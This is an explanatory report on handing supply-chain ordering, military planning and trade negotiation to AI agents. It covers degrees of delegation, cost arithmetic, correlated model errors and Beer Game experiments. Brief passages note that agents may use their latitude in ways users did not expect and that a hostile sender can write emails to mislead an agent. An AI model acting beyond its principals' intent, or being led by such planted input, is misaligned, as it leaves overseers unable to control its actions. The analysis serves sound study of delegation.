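# Delegating supply chains, military planning and trade negotiation to AI agents

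## The three jobs and the degrees of delegation

Delegating to an AI agent means giving software a decision that a person or office used to make. Businesses have begun to do this with orders, freight and purchasing, armed forces are trying it with plans, and researchers have simulated trade talks between agents. A supermarket chain might let an agent watch its stock and reorder pasta when a shop runs low. An air force might have one draft the plan for an air operation, down to the aircraft, routes and tankers. A trade ministry might have one exchange tariff offers with another government, such as a lower duty on cheese in return for a lower duty on machine parts. All three need to know which decisions they can hand over, how well an agent will make them, and what they must set up before and afterwards.

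### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software, for example by placing an order. Other definitions exist, and none is standard. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers measure such systems, note that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Two products sold to a purchaser as agents may therefore have little in common, since one might look up a price when a clerk asks for it while the other pursues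 a purchasing target for weeks.

Older automation follows instructions that somebody has fully spelled out. A reorder rule might be "order 500 units whenever stock falls below 200". Optimisation software can find the best values itself, but only after an analyst has written the costs, capacities and target as equations. Suppose a supplier emails to say that its factory has flooded. The rule keeps ordering from that factory, and the optimiser keeps planning around full capacity until somebody changes the number. An agent can read the email, correct the capacity figure, run the same optimiser again, find another supplier and write the order. Agents therefore often operate the older tools rather than replace them, and take over the job of framing the problem.

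IBM's *AI agents in the supply chain* makes much the same distinction between rule-based systems, which follow fixed instructions, and agents, which take in new data, reason about possible actions and act in context, for instance by rerouting a shipment or rebalancing inventory. IBM sells such systems, and its account describes their intended uses without measurements from a deployment. On the military side, *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) also contrasts software that follows predefined rules with agents that adapt to a changing situation. Liikola and Blomvall, both officers, argue for a different way of planning but do not test it.

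In exchange for this flexibility, users give up some discretion to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents interpret vague and under-specified instructions, which gives them more latitude in how they carry out a task. An agent told to keep the shops stocked without tying up too much cash has to decide how much is too much. With a reorder rule, the person who wrote the rule has already decided that, and anyone can look it up. The study therefore goes beyond the usual question of how much authority users transfer and examines whether agents then use it as those users expected.

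### Four degrees of delegation

An organisation can decide how much to delegate to an agent separately from how capable the agent is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers design an agent's autonomy. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a less capable one run alone on a small, well-defined task. Engineers have been drawing up scales of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, devised for the remote control of undersea equipment; the levels of self-driving are a later example. Four degrees of delegation are enough for the three jobs in this report. The examples that follow are invented to show where one degree ends and the next begins.

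*Advice* is the lowest degree of delegation. The agent proposes, and a person decides and acts. In the supermarket chain, it recommends 40 cases of pasta, and a buyer types in that order or a different one. In the air force, it draws up several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, and the staff compare them and write the orders. In the ministry, it suggests a counter-offer on cheese, which the negotiator may or may not put to the other side. The agent still queries databases and runs calculations, but nothing outside the office changes until a person acts.

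With *approval*, the agent prepares the action itself, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. The agent fills in the purchase order, and the buyer presses a button to approve it. It writes the tasking for the tanker aircraft, and an officer signs it before any unit receives it. It drafts the formal tariff offer, and the chief negotiator clears it for sending. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Approval leaves the person far less to do than advice does, which makes it attractive but also dangerous, because the person can accept in a second something that may take an hour to check properly.

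In *supervised action*, also called human on the loop, the agent acts within set limits without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. The chain's agent places orders up to a daily cap while a planner watches on a screen. The air force's agent reassigns tankers from a fixed pool during the flying day, and the duty officer can halt it. The ministry's agent trades offers within a range of tariff rates the minister has set, while officials read every message and can break off the talks.

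With *unsupervised action*, people look only at results, if they look at all. The agent restocks cleaning supplies, and a manager sees the monthly bill. It reschedules routine cargo flights overnight, and the staff see the delivery totals at the end of the week. It settles the product codes in a tariff annex with the other government's agent, and officials see the finished annex.

The loop phrases have specific meanings in weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains how Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes them. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor and halt the engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated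 it. These definitions only partly fit office work. The operator of an in-the-loop weapon picks the target and the machine carries out the choice, whereas under approval the agent picks first and the person responds. The directive also applies only to weapons, so its rules do not cover software that only drafts a plan, even for a strike.

A label can also suggest more human control than an arrangement provides. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all of its agent work currently has a human in the loop. Ceder also reports that personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, the agents' teams check in with the human team daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may continue doing without human intervention. Watching and a daily check-in sound closer to supervised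 action than to approval. That may be a sensible way to run routine cyber work, but someone who heard only "human in the loop" would picture a person approving each step.

Most real handovers will mix the degrees. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). Their approver steps in only for consequential actions and for obstacles that the agent cannot clear alone, which in the terms above means approval for some actions and a looser degree for the rest. Similarly, a purchasing department might let the agent place orders below $5,000 under supervision and require a signature for anything larger. These rules belong in the *mandate*, the written statement of what an agent may decide, within what limits, and when it must ask.

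### What "taking over" can mean

People who say that agents will take over a job may mean any of three things. The agent may do most of the work, meaning the hours of gathering, calculating and drafting. It may make most of the decisions, with its choices taking effect unchanged. Or it may hold the authority, meaning the right to commit the organisation and to change or withdraw the mandate. An agent can have a lot of one and almost none of another.

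An Air Force experiment shows people delegating work to AI while keeping authority over decisions. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the service, describes DASH 3, a 2025 trial in which seven teams tested AI tools that generate courses of action for a simulated battle. The tools produced them in under a minute, while people typically needed around 19. Of the options from the best tools, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones. The gap may well be overstated, because it compares the best tools with typical people and was reported by the organisation that ran the trial. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs about 80% solutions and a good starting point. If a tool does in a minute most of what took a staff 19, it has taken over much of the drafting, but the Air Force is explicit that people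 make the final decisions.

In stock ordering, by contrast, an agent can make nearly all the decisions and hold no authority. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 10,000 orders a week and sends the 100 largest to a buyer. If the small orders average $200 and the large ones $50,000, the agent decides 99% of the orders but about 28% of the spending, so its share of the decisions depends on whether you count orders or money. Neither figure measures authority, which stays with whoever set the threshold and can lower it at any time.

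People can also keep formal authority while an agent in effect makes the decisions. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that ask for approval, because users take less care over what they accept as they disengage. A negotiator who approves every draft offer unread, for example, has let the agent decide. An organisation chart would not show this. A count of how often the negotiator changed or rejected a draft might, although the count would also be low if the agent were very good.

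Definitions of delegation differ on whether it transfers responsibility as well as authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* describes it as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also includes responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries between the parties. The narrower definition fits these three jobs better at present, because the institutions involved have no way to hold software responsible. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, describes the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". An agent can do a staff officer's work, but that wording excludes it from the chain of command.

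### The jobs side by side

In a supply chain, firms forecast demand, buy and move goods to meet it, and start again as new sales figures come in. In military planning, a staff turns a commander's aim into courses of action, compares them and writes up the chosen one as orders. In a trade negotiation, governments exchange requests and offers until they have a text that each can sign and get approved at home.

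| | Supply chains | Military planning | Trade negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical decisions | How much to reorder, which carrier, which supplier | Which forces, by what route, when, with what support | Which tariffs to cut, how far and how fast, and what to ask in return |
| How many | Thousands a day in a large firm, most of them small | A few large choices and many details that hang on them | Thousands of tariff lines, but few complete offers |
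| When the result shows | Days to months | Hours to months once fighting starts; never, for plans that nobody carries out | Years |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Often, at a price: cancel, return, sell at a discount | Easily in a draft; often not at all once forces act | Easily in a draft; with difficulty after an offer, and harder still after ratification |
| Is an opponent trying to mislead? | Rarely in ordering, often in bargaining with suppliers | Yes, as a matter of course | Yes, about its limits, though both sides may want a deal |
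| Who holds authority today | Managers and buyers, within spending limits | Commanders, within the chain of command | Governments, and in many countries the legislature as well |

Stock ordering looks the easiest to delegate on nearly every row. It involves many small decisions with quick results, and mistakes lose money but seldom do other harm. The number of decisions matters because an organisation can learn an agent's error rate from 10,000 orders but not from two trade agreements. Quick results also make the error rate easier to learn. A ministry that handed over a tariff negotiation this year might not know until the 2030s whether the agent had given away too much, and by then it would have replaced the agent several times.

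Tasks within each job also vary more than the columns show. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that bear on delegation, including how severe a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether its effects can be reversed. They count drafting an email as reversible but sending it as irreversible. Similarly, a purchase order, an air plan or a tariff offer is harmless as a draft but hard to take back once someone releases it. Severity varies by task too. Closing the supply line to a company's only factory can do more damage than a poor draft plan for a military exercise, even though military planning is generally seen as the more dangerous field. The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, aims to use agents for both planning and action. Its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) includes a project named Agent Network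 for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Anyone who has to make or judge a handover in one of these jobs can start with three questions.

Whether an agent is reliable enough depends as much on the degree of delegation as on the agent. If 3% of a tool's draft plans are unsound, competent staff can throw them out, but the same rate among 10,000 unsupervised orders means 300 bad ones. One good trial is also not enough to show that an agent is reliable. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the DASH 3 results with other recent Air Force tests in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors, the kind that a hurried reviewer is likely to miss.

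A human operator knows that a bad decision today can affect their own future, which makes them more careful before anything goes wrong. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that nothing equivalent works on an agent. When an agent errs, the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. Unless someone has agreed beforehand to answer for its errors, the search for a responsible person will begin after the loss.

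Liikola and Blomvall look forward to agents that shape strategy as well as execute tasks, with humans and agents planning together. If an agent draws up five courses of action and a commander picks one, the commander has made a decision, but the agent has also decided which options the commander never sees.

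## Choosing which decisions to hand over

The tasks within each of the three jobs differ too much for an organisation to delegate the job as a whole. It has to split the job into tasks first, then decide whether to delegate each one.

### Splitting the job

Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such systems, would let an agent collect freight bids from carriers, compare them, check them against contracts and book the truck. It would leave disputes and decisions to pay for premium freight to a person. In purchasing, it would have agents handle routine orders and invoices and leave supplier strategy and complex negotiations to people. Deloitte reports no results from a company that has tried this, but the division is sensible because it falls roughly where mistakes start to cost much more.

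Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task until a person or a test can check each result. Choosing an aluminium supplier is too large a task by this standard, because nobody will know for years whether the choice was good. But parts of it can be checked, such as listing the mills that make the right grade, collecting their prices and delivery records, and searching their accounts for signs of trouble. That leaves the decision whether to depend on a single mill at all, which people should make themselves.

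For work between states, Pozniak and Sania (2026) propose five bounded tasks in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*: mapping the actors and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language, and tracking whether parties comply. Each task produces something an official can examine, and responsibility then returns to an accountable person. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a formal argument against handing over everything. It treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty and finds that delegating every decision requires an AI system whose aims match the user's almost perfectly, even if the system is transparent and reasons flawlessly about probabilities.

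Splitting a large decision into small ones has its own danger. An agent that places each order with the cheapest supplier can leave a company with only one supplier after 300 orders, although nobody decided to rely on just one. Somebody has to monitor the combined effect of the small decisions.

### Five properties to sort by

*Frequency* is how often the decision comes up. Frequent decisions give an organisation errors to count, and their savings add up enough to justify the work of setting up an agent. Saving two dollars on a decision made twice a year would never justify that work.

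*Speed of feedback* is how soon anyone learns whether the decision was good. It limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If an agent misreads carriers' fuel surcharges, it makes bad bookings for three days when the invoices arrive within three days, but for a year when they arrive annually.

An action's *reversibility* can depend on a detail. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask before acting when they should, includes pairs of almost identical actions, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. Similarly, a shipper can cancel a freight booking until the truck is loaded, so the booking can become irreversible within an afternoon.

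*Agreement on what a good result is* means that the people entitled to judge the result would judge it the same way. Everyone can agree on whether a truck was late. But governments, as Pozniak and Sania point out, pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at the same time, so defining success, including by giving an agent a single target to maximise, is partly a political act.

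*Presence of an opponent* means that somebody gains from the agent's mistakes and can learn to cause them. Error rates measured without an opponent are then unreliable. An agent that misreads one ordinary email in a hundred may misread most of the emails that a hostile sender writes to mislead it.

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommendations for shoppers' agents, uses similar criteria. It favours leaving a decision to the agent when the user can state clear preferences, someone can verify the outcome, and the stakes are low. Armies and trade ministries face opponents, which shoppers seldom do, so they also need to consider whether an opponent could exploit the agent.

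The table applies the five properties to twelve decisions. The entries are judgements about ordinary conditions, and the last column gives a starting degree of delegation.

| Decision | How often | When the result shows | Can people undo it? | Agreement on a good result? | Opponent? | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a stocked item | Daily | Days to weeks | Usually, at a price | High | No | Supervised action |
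| Book a carrier for a routine load | Daily | Days | Until loading | High | Rarely | Supervised action |
| Pay for air freight to rescue a late order | Weekly | Days | No, once it flies | Fair | Rarely | Approval |
| Agree a price with a regular supplier | Monthly | Months, for quality | Until signing | Fair | Yes | Approval |
| Choose a sole supplier | Every few years | Years | Slowly and expensively | Low | Yes, during bidding | Advice |
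| Reorder spare parts for a training base | Daily | Weeks | Usually | High | Rarely | Supervised action |
| Assign tankers to planned flights | Daily | Hours | Until take-off | Fair | Yes, in war | Approval |
| Move fuel stocks before a war | Rarely | Months, or never | The fuel yes, the signal no | Low | Yes | Advice |
| Choose a course of action | Once per operation | Days to months | Not once forces act | Low | Yes | Advice |
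| Match product codes in two tariff schedules | Thousands per agreement | Days, if someone checks | Until signing | High | Rarely | Supervised action |
| Make the next tariff offer | Dozens per negotiation | Years | With difficulty | Low | Yes | Advice |
| Word one treaty clause | Hundreds per agreement | Years, often in a dispute | Only if both sides agree | Low | Yes | Advice |

Choosing a sole supplier is hard because it lowers the price every month but may cause a loss only once in twenty years. Ford was close to having a sole supplier of aluminium for its best-selling truck. After a fire in September 2025 at a New York plant owned by that supplier, Novelis, analysts warned of a cost of up to $1 billion, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Novelis hot mill fire risks $1bn hit to Ford F-150 output*. A company can recover part of such a loss. Bloomberg's *Ford Soars Most in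 Five Years on Plans to Blunt Fire Fallout* (2025) reported that Ford planned to build 50,000 more trucks in 2026 to make up for lost output. But an agent that learned only from monthly purchasing costs would have had no evidence of the risk before the fire.

Moving fuel towards a border may not be reversible, even though the same tankers can carry it back, because the other side may have seen them and called up its reserves. If no war follows, nobody can tell whether the fuel deterred one or whether none was coming. An agent can calculate how much fuel each unit burns, find depots with room and schedule the convoys, but deciding whether and when to send them means deciding what to signal to an adversary.

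The substance of a trade deal can depend on a few words in a treaty clause. Suppose a draft lets a country block food imports "when necessary to protect health", and a negotiator proposes "when it considers this necessary". The second version lets the importing country decide for itself whether blocking imports is necessary. An agent can find every earlier treaty that used either wording and flag the obligations each wording creates. Which version is better depends on whether the ministry expects its country to block imports or to have its exports blocked.

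### A break-even rule

Sorting gives a rough order. For decisions with a price, simple arithmetic goes further:

Net gain per decision = s − r − p(1 − c)L

Here s is the saving from using the agent, r the cost of review, p the share of decisions the agent gets wrong, c the share of those errors that review catches, and L the loss from an uncaught error. The dollar figures below are invented.

Suppose delegating a reorder saves $2 of a buyer's time, with an error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $200 per error. Without review, errors cost an average of $1.00 per order, so the gain is $1.00. If a review costs $0.80 and catches 90% of errors, the average cost of errors falls to $0.10 and the gain rises slightly, to $1.10. In general, review pays when its cost, r, is less than p × c × L, the error rate times the share of errors caught times the loss per error, which is $0.90 here. Lonkar (2026) derives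 a rule of this kind for sending uncertain documents to a person in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Lonkar also warns against lumping errors together, because reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 does harm that a wrong letter in a paragraph of text does not. An organisation should calculate p × c × L separately for each serious type of error and add up the results.

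A buyer who has time to check only some orders should choose those where a check is expected to save the most, even if they are not the largest. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that this is the best use of limited review capacity. Suppose a $50,000 order to a familiar supplier has a 0.1% chance of being a total loss, and a $500 order to an unknown one has a 20% chance. If review catches 90% of errors, checking the large order saves $45 on average and checking the small one saves $90.

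Unreviewed errors can also compound, as when a wrong stock count leads to a wrong forecast and then to a wrong order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example, when the harm before compounding is about a third of the cost of review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When that harm is 80% of the cost of review, the share drops to 8%. The exact figures depend on assumed parameters, but without compounding, the cheapest policy in both cases would be to review nothing.

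An agent drafting a treaty clause might save $20,000 of lawyers' time, but an uncaught error might cost $50 million. Leaving out the cost of review, the ministry at least breaks even only if no more than one clause in 2,500 (0.04%) contains an uncaught error. This limit applies to errors left after review. If the lawyers who check the drafts catch 99% of serious errors, the agent can make them in up to 4% of its drafts.

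The 0.04% threshold is also based on the assumption that people would have written the clause flawlessly. If human drafters let through serious errors in 0.1% of clauses, avoiding those errors saves another $50,000 per clause, which raises the threshold to 0.14%. Most of that threshold now comes from the human error rate. When errors are this expensive, the ministry should mainly ask whether the agent and its reviewers make fewer serious ones than people working alone, not how much it saves on drafting.

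### Where the arithmetic fails

Some losses can't be measured in money. An official can estimate what a badly drafted tariff clause would cost exporters, but not what keeping an ally's trust or avoiding a war is worth. Putting a number on L anyway makes matters worse, because the result looks as reliable as the reorder calculation. It is more honest to leave these decisions out of the formula and have someone with the proper authority decide openly.

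Other losses can be priced but fall partly on others. A cyber attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025 cost the UK an estimated £1.9 billion, spread over about 5,000 businesses, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The carmaker bore a little over half. No AI agent was at fault, but if an agent's error stopped the same factories, the losses would spread in the same way, and a company that counted only its own would set L at about half its true size. The gap can be wider for states. Pozniak and Sania give the example of a failed mediation that sends refugees into countries that had no part in the talks.

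The error rate may be unknown too. Identical runs of one agent can differ, and an agent that has made no errors so far may still make them, as Lonkar shows formally. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.04% of treaty clauses contain an uncaught error, a ministry would need about 7,500 comparable clauses in a row without such an error, which no ministry has.

### Errors that occur together

The rule also treats errors as independent. Agents built on the same model tend to get the same cases wrong, so adding more of them helps little. Researchers measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when two agents' errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. N agents with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 among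 copies of one model, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models raised that only to about 2.2. Their models were small and their questions had two possible answers, so the figures may not apply to large models planning a convoy.

Evidence on larger models is mostly similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading models used as judges also correlated, at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Comparing models in pairs can understate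 how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, though this result rests on only 17 problems.

Models from different vendors do not always make the same errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated over 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, although a cluster of other models reached 0.90. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher picks. For instance, if some questions are harder than others, one would expect many models to miss them. Difficulty may help explain the agreement, but a firm still loses money when both of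 its agents miss a hard case. It should measure how often the agents make the same errors on its own decisions before it counts a second vendor as protection.

Many organisations will be tempted to have a second model review the first one's work. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, c, the share of errors that review catches, will be far below the reviewer's general accuracy. If the reviewer of the reorders catches 50% of errors instead of 90%, the gain falls from $1.10 to $0.70, and the firm would do better with no review. Legal wording looks especially exposed to shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

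Agents at different organisations can also make the same error. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that ordering agents consistently give too little weight to goods already on their way, as people do. If the agents of twenty retailers that share a manufacturer make this mistake in the same week, the manufacturer receives twenty inflated orders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined shared errors in a simulated financial market. Adding AI traders brought prices closer to true value when their information was accurate, but when every trader read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether this happens outside finance, but a false report of a port closure, whether mistaken or planted, could plausibly have the same effect if every purchasing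 agent read it. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies who share a vendor may fail together.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) modeled AI wealth advice and found that varying the automated rules reduced joint selling, but using different providers did not. Retailers that want to avoid reordering at the same time may therefore need different reorder dates and thresholds as well as different models.

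### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a supermarket chain's agent places 10,000 of the reorders above each week without review. If errors are independent, about 50 orders go wrong each week, the chain gains about $10,000 a week, and it will practically never have a losing week. Now suppose instead that the agent makes no errors for 199 weeks and gets every order wrong in the 200th. The error rate is still 0.5% and the average gain is still $10,000 a week, but the chain loses nearly $2 million in the 200th week.

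The argument for judging an agent by its average performance is that, over many small, independent decisions, the organisation's results will be very close to that average. Human buyers have worst cases too, and an organisation that looks only at the worst case may keep paying for slower, less accurate work out of fear of a rare disaster, even though estimates of such disasters are usually the least reliable numbers in the calculation.

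The case for judging by *tail loss*, the loss in the rare worst cases, is that an organisation has to survive those cases to get the average result. A supply chain with $1 million in reserve does not reach week 201. Tail loss also matters when decisions are few and large. If uncaught errors run at 0.03%, a ministry that delegates 100 of the treaty clauses above gains $500,000 on average but accepts a 3% chance of losing at least $50 million. Few ministers would accept that risk, and they would be right to refuse it, because they will not negotiate enough treaties for their results to approach the average.

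Averages are a good guide only if the organisation could absorb the loss from all the errors happening at once. The chain should therefore find out how a week of 10,000 wrong orders would affect it before it works out what the average order earns.

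## Letting agents order and hold stock

Orders across a whole supply chain can become wildly erratic even when the software has no faults and each firm follows a sensible ordering rule. The interaction between firms that causes this also magnifies any mistakes their agents make.

### The order-up-to rule

Whoever reorders stock must balance the cost of holding too much against the cost of running out. Because deliveries take time, they must also choose a quantity before they know what customers will buy. Under the standard method, called the order-up-to rule, they set a target and order enough to bring the stock position up to it.

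Order = target − stock position

Stock position = stock on hand + goods on order − goods owed to customers

If the position is already above the target, the buyer orders nothing. The position has to include goods on order, because a buyer who forgets them will order the same goods again every week until they arrive.

Suppose a shop sells 4 cases of beer a week and sets its target at three times the previous week's demand, or 12 cases. In an ordinary week, its position falls from 12 to 8 and it orders 4. Then customers buy 8 cases in one week. The position falls to 4, the target rises to 24, and the shop orders 20, of which 8 replace what it sold and 12 build its stock up to the new target.

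The wholesaler sees only an order for 20. If it uses the same rule and also started at 12, its position falls to −8, its target rises to 60, and it orders 68. The next week the shop orders 8, so the wholesaler's target drops to 24. Its position is 52, so it orders nothing.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 68 |
| 3 to 6 | 8 a week | 8 a week | 0 |
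| 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This is the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. When customers wanted 4 more cases than usual, the shop ordered 16 more and the wholesaler ordered 64 more. If a distributor and a factory used the same rule, the distributor would order 256 more than usual and the factory would brew 1,024 more. The orders grow without anyone panicking, because each firm treats one week's orders as a forecast for the next three.

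A steadier forecast prevents most of the damage. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, derive how fast the swings grow when demand varies at random. Each link multiplies the variance of orders (the square of their standard deviation) by at least:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks the target covers, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest week. The shop above has θ = 3 and λ = 1, so Γ is 25. With λ = 0.1, Γ would fall to about 1.7, but the shop would take many weeks to adjust to a lasting rise in demand. The formula assumes that firms can send surplus goods back, so it only approximates a real chain.

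### Agents against students

The Beer Game, a classroom contest from MIT, simulates this chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, one each, and their only decision each week is how much to order. They can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Players pay 0.50 a week for each case they hold and 1.00 for each case they owe. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

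Long and colleagues gave all four jobs to AI agents, which placed orders without approval. They ran each model 30 times with the same demand and instructions, and compared the results with those of 12 cohorts of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. The best setup used a small Qwen model, capped the agents' budgets and showed them current customer demand. Its average cost was 80% below the students'. The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in its table of results. Without the budget cap or demand data, GPT-5 mini's costs were still 33% lower than the students', while the older GPT-4o mini's were more than twice the students'.

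The students' average is a weak benchmark because a few very bad games raised it sharply. In the 20-week game, the average was 3,207, but the median team spent 1,735. The best setup's saving falls from 80% to 62% when measured against the median instead of the average. GPT-5 mini on its own spent 2,142, more than the median team. The best student team spent 696, less than the small Qwen model's average of 728 without help. Professionals might not have done much better than the students, since Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced managers and students got similar results.

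The students' average also leaves out the worst team, whose costs reached 208,920. Including it would raise the average above 20,000. An organisation worried about rare, large losses could reasonably count that team's result in the agents' favour.

The table shows how much the agents' own results varied between runs of a longer, 25-week game. Each run is one complete game from the same starting point. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

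| Agents' model, over 30 runs | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The seven student teams that played this version had costs from 1,583 to 79,879, so even the worst agent runs cost far less than the worst student team. But that isn't enough for a company that books trucks and factory shifts around its orders. If GPT-5 mini ran its supply chain, the company would have to budget for costs of 3,900 and be able to survive 8,600. Low variation isn't enough either. GPT-4o mini had the lowest variation of any model in the 20-week game, at 13%, because it consistently performed badly.

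*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues on the same experiments, reported that the newest models overcame the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, an independent study from April 2026, contradicts this. It put agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models through 32 runs of a 20-week Beer Game in which customers bought between 0 and 8 cases at random. Whichever model the agents used, orders became more variable further up the chain.

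The agents in that study still ordered more steadily than people did. When players could see only their own stock, the average variance of orders was between 29 and 58 for the agent teams, against 1,148 and 8,434 for two groups of human players. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people. A typical agent team was therefore only somewhat steadier than a typical human team, and the averages differ so much because a few human players placed enormous orders.

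### Agent bullwhip

Identical runs differ because a model's output is partly random. With the same stock figures in front of it, an agent may order 8 cases in one run and 10 in another. The different order changes next week's stock, which changes next week's order, and it also changes what the supplier sees. Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect appears when one compares the weeks of a single run. To find agent bullwhip, one compares the same week across many runs:

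Ψ = variance of a firm's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs

A value above 1 means the differences between runs grow as orders move up the chain. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders are four times as spread out, so their variance is 16 times as large and Ψ is 16. Long and colleagues use a similar ratio to compare one firm's variance in successive weeks.

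When Qwen-3 4B played the game repeatedly, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, and the differences grew as the game went on. The agents received information about their costs throughout, but this did not make them more consistent. A pilot that lasts only a few weeks, or covers only the retailer, could easily miss the problem.

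Some of the variation in a firm's orders comes from its customers and some from its own agent. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity:

Total variance = variance of the average order between demand paths + average variance between runs on the same demand path

The first term is the demand-driven part and the second is the decision-driven part. Suppose an agent orders 6 or 10 cases when demand is quiet and 16 or 20 when it is busy, with all four amounts equally likely. Its average order is 8 cases in quiet times and 18 in busy ones, so the demand-driven variance is 25. Within each condition, its orders are 2 cases above or below the average, so the decision-driven variance is 4 and the total is 29. Steadier customer demand would reduce the demand-driven part but not the decision-driven part.

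To isolate the decision-driven part, Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more upstream and in later weeks. Their mathematical model shows how small errors can cause this. Suppose customer demand is constant, every firm covers three weeks of demand with the cautious forecast described earlier (Γ of about 1.7), and each firm's target contains a random error with a standard deviation of one case. A firm that aims one case too high orders one case too many this week and one too few the next. The retailer's orders then have a standard deviation of 1.4 cases, and the factory's at least 4.6.

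### What made the agents steadier

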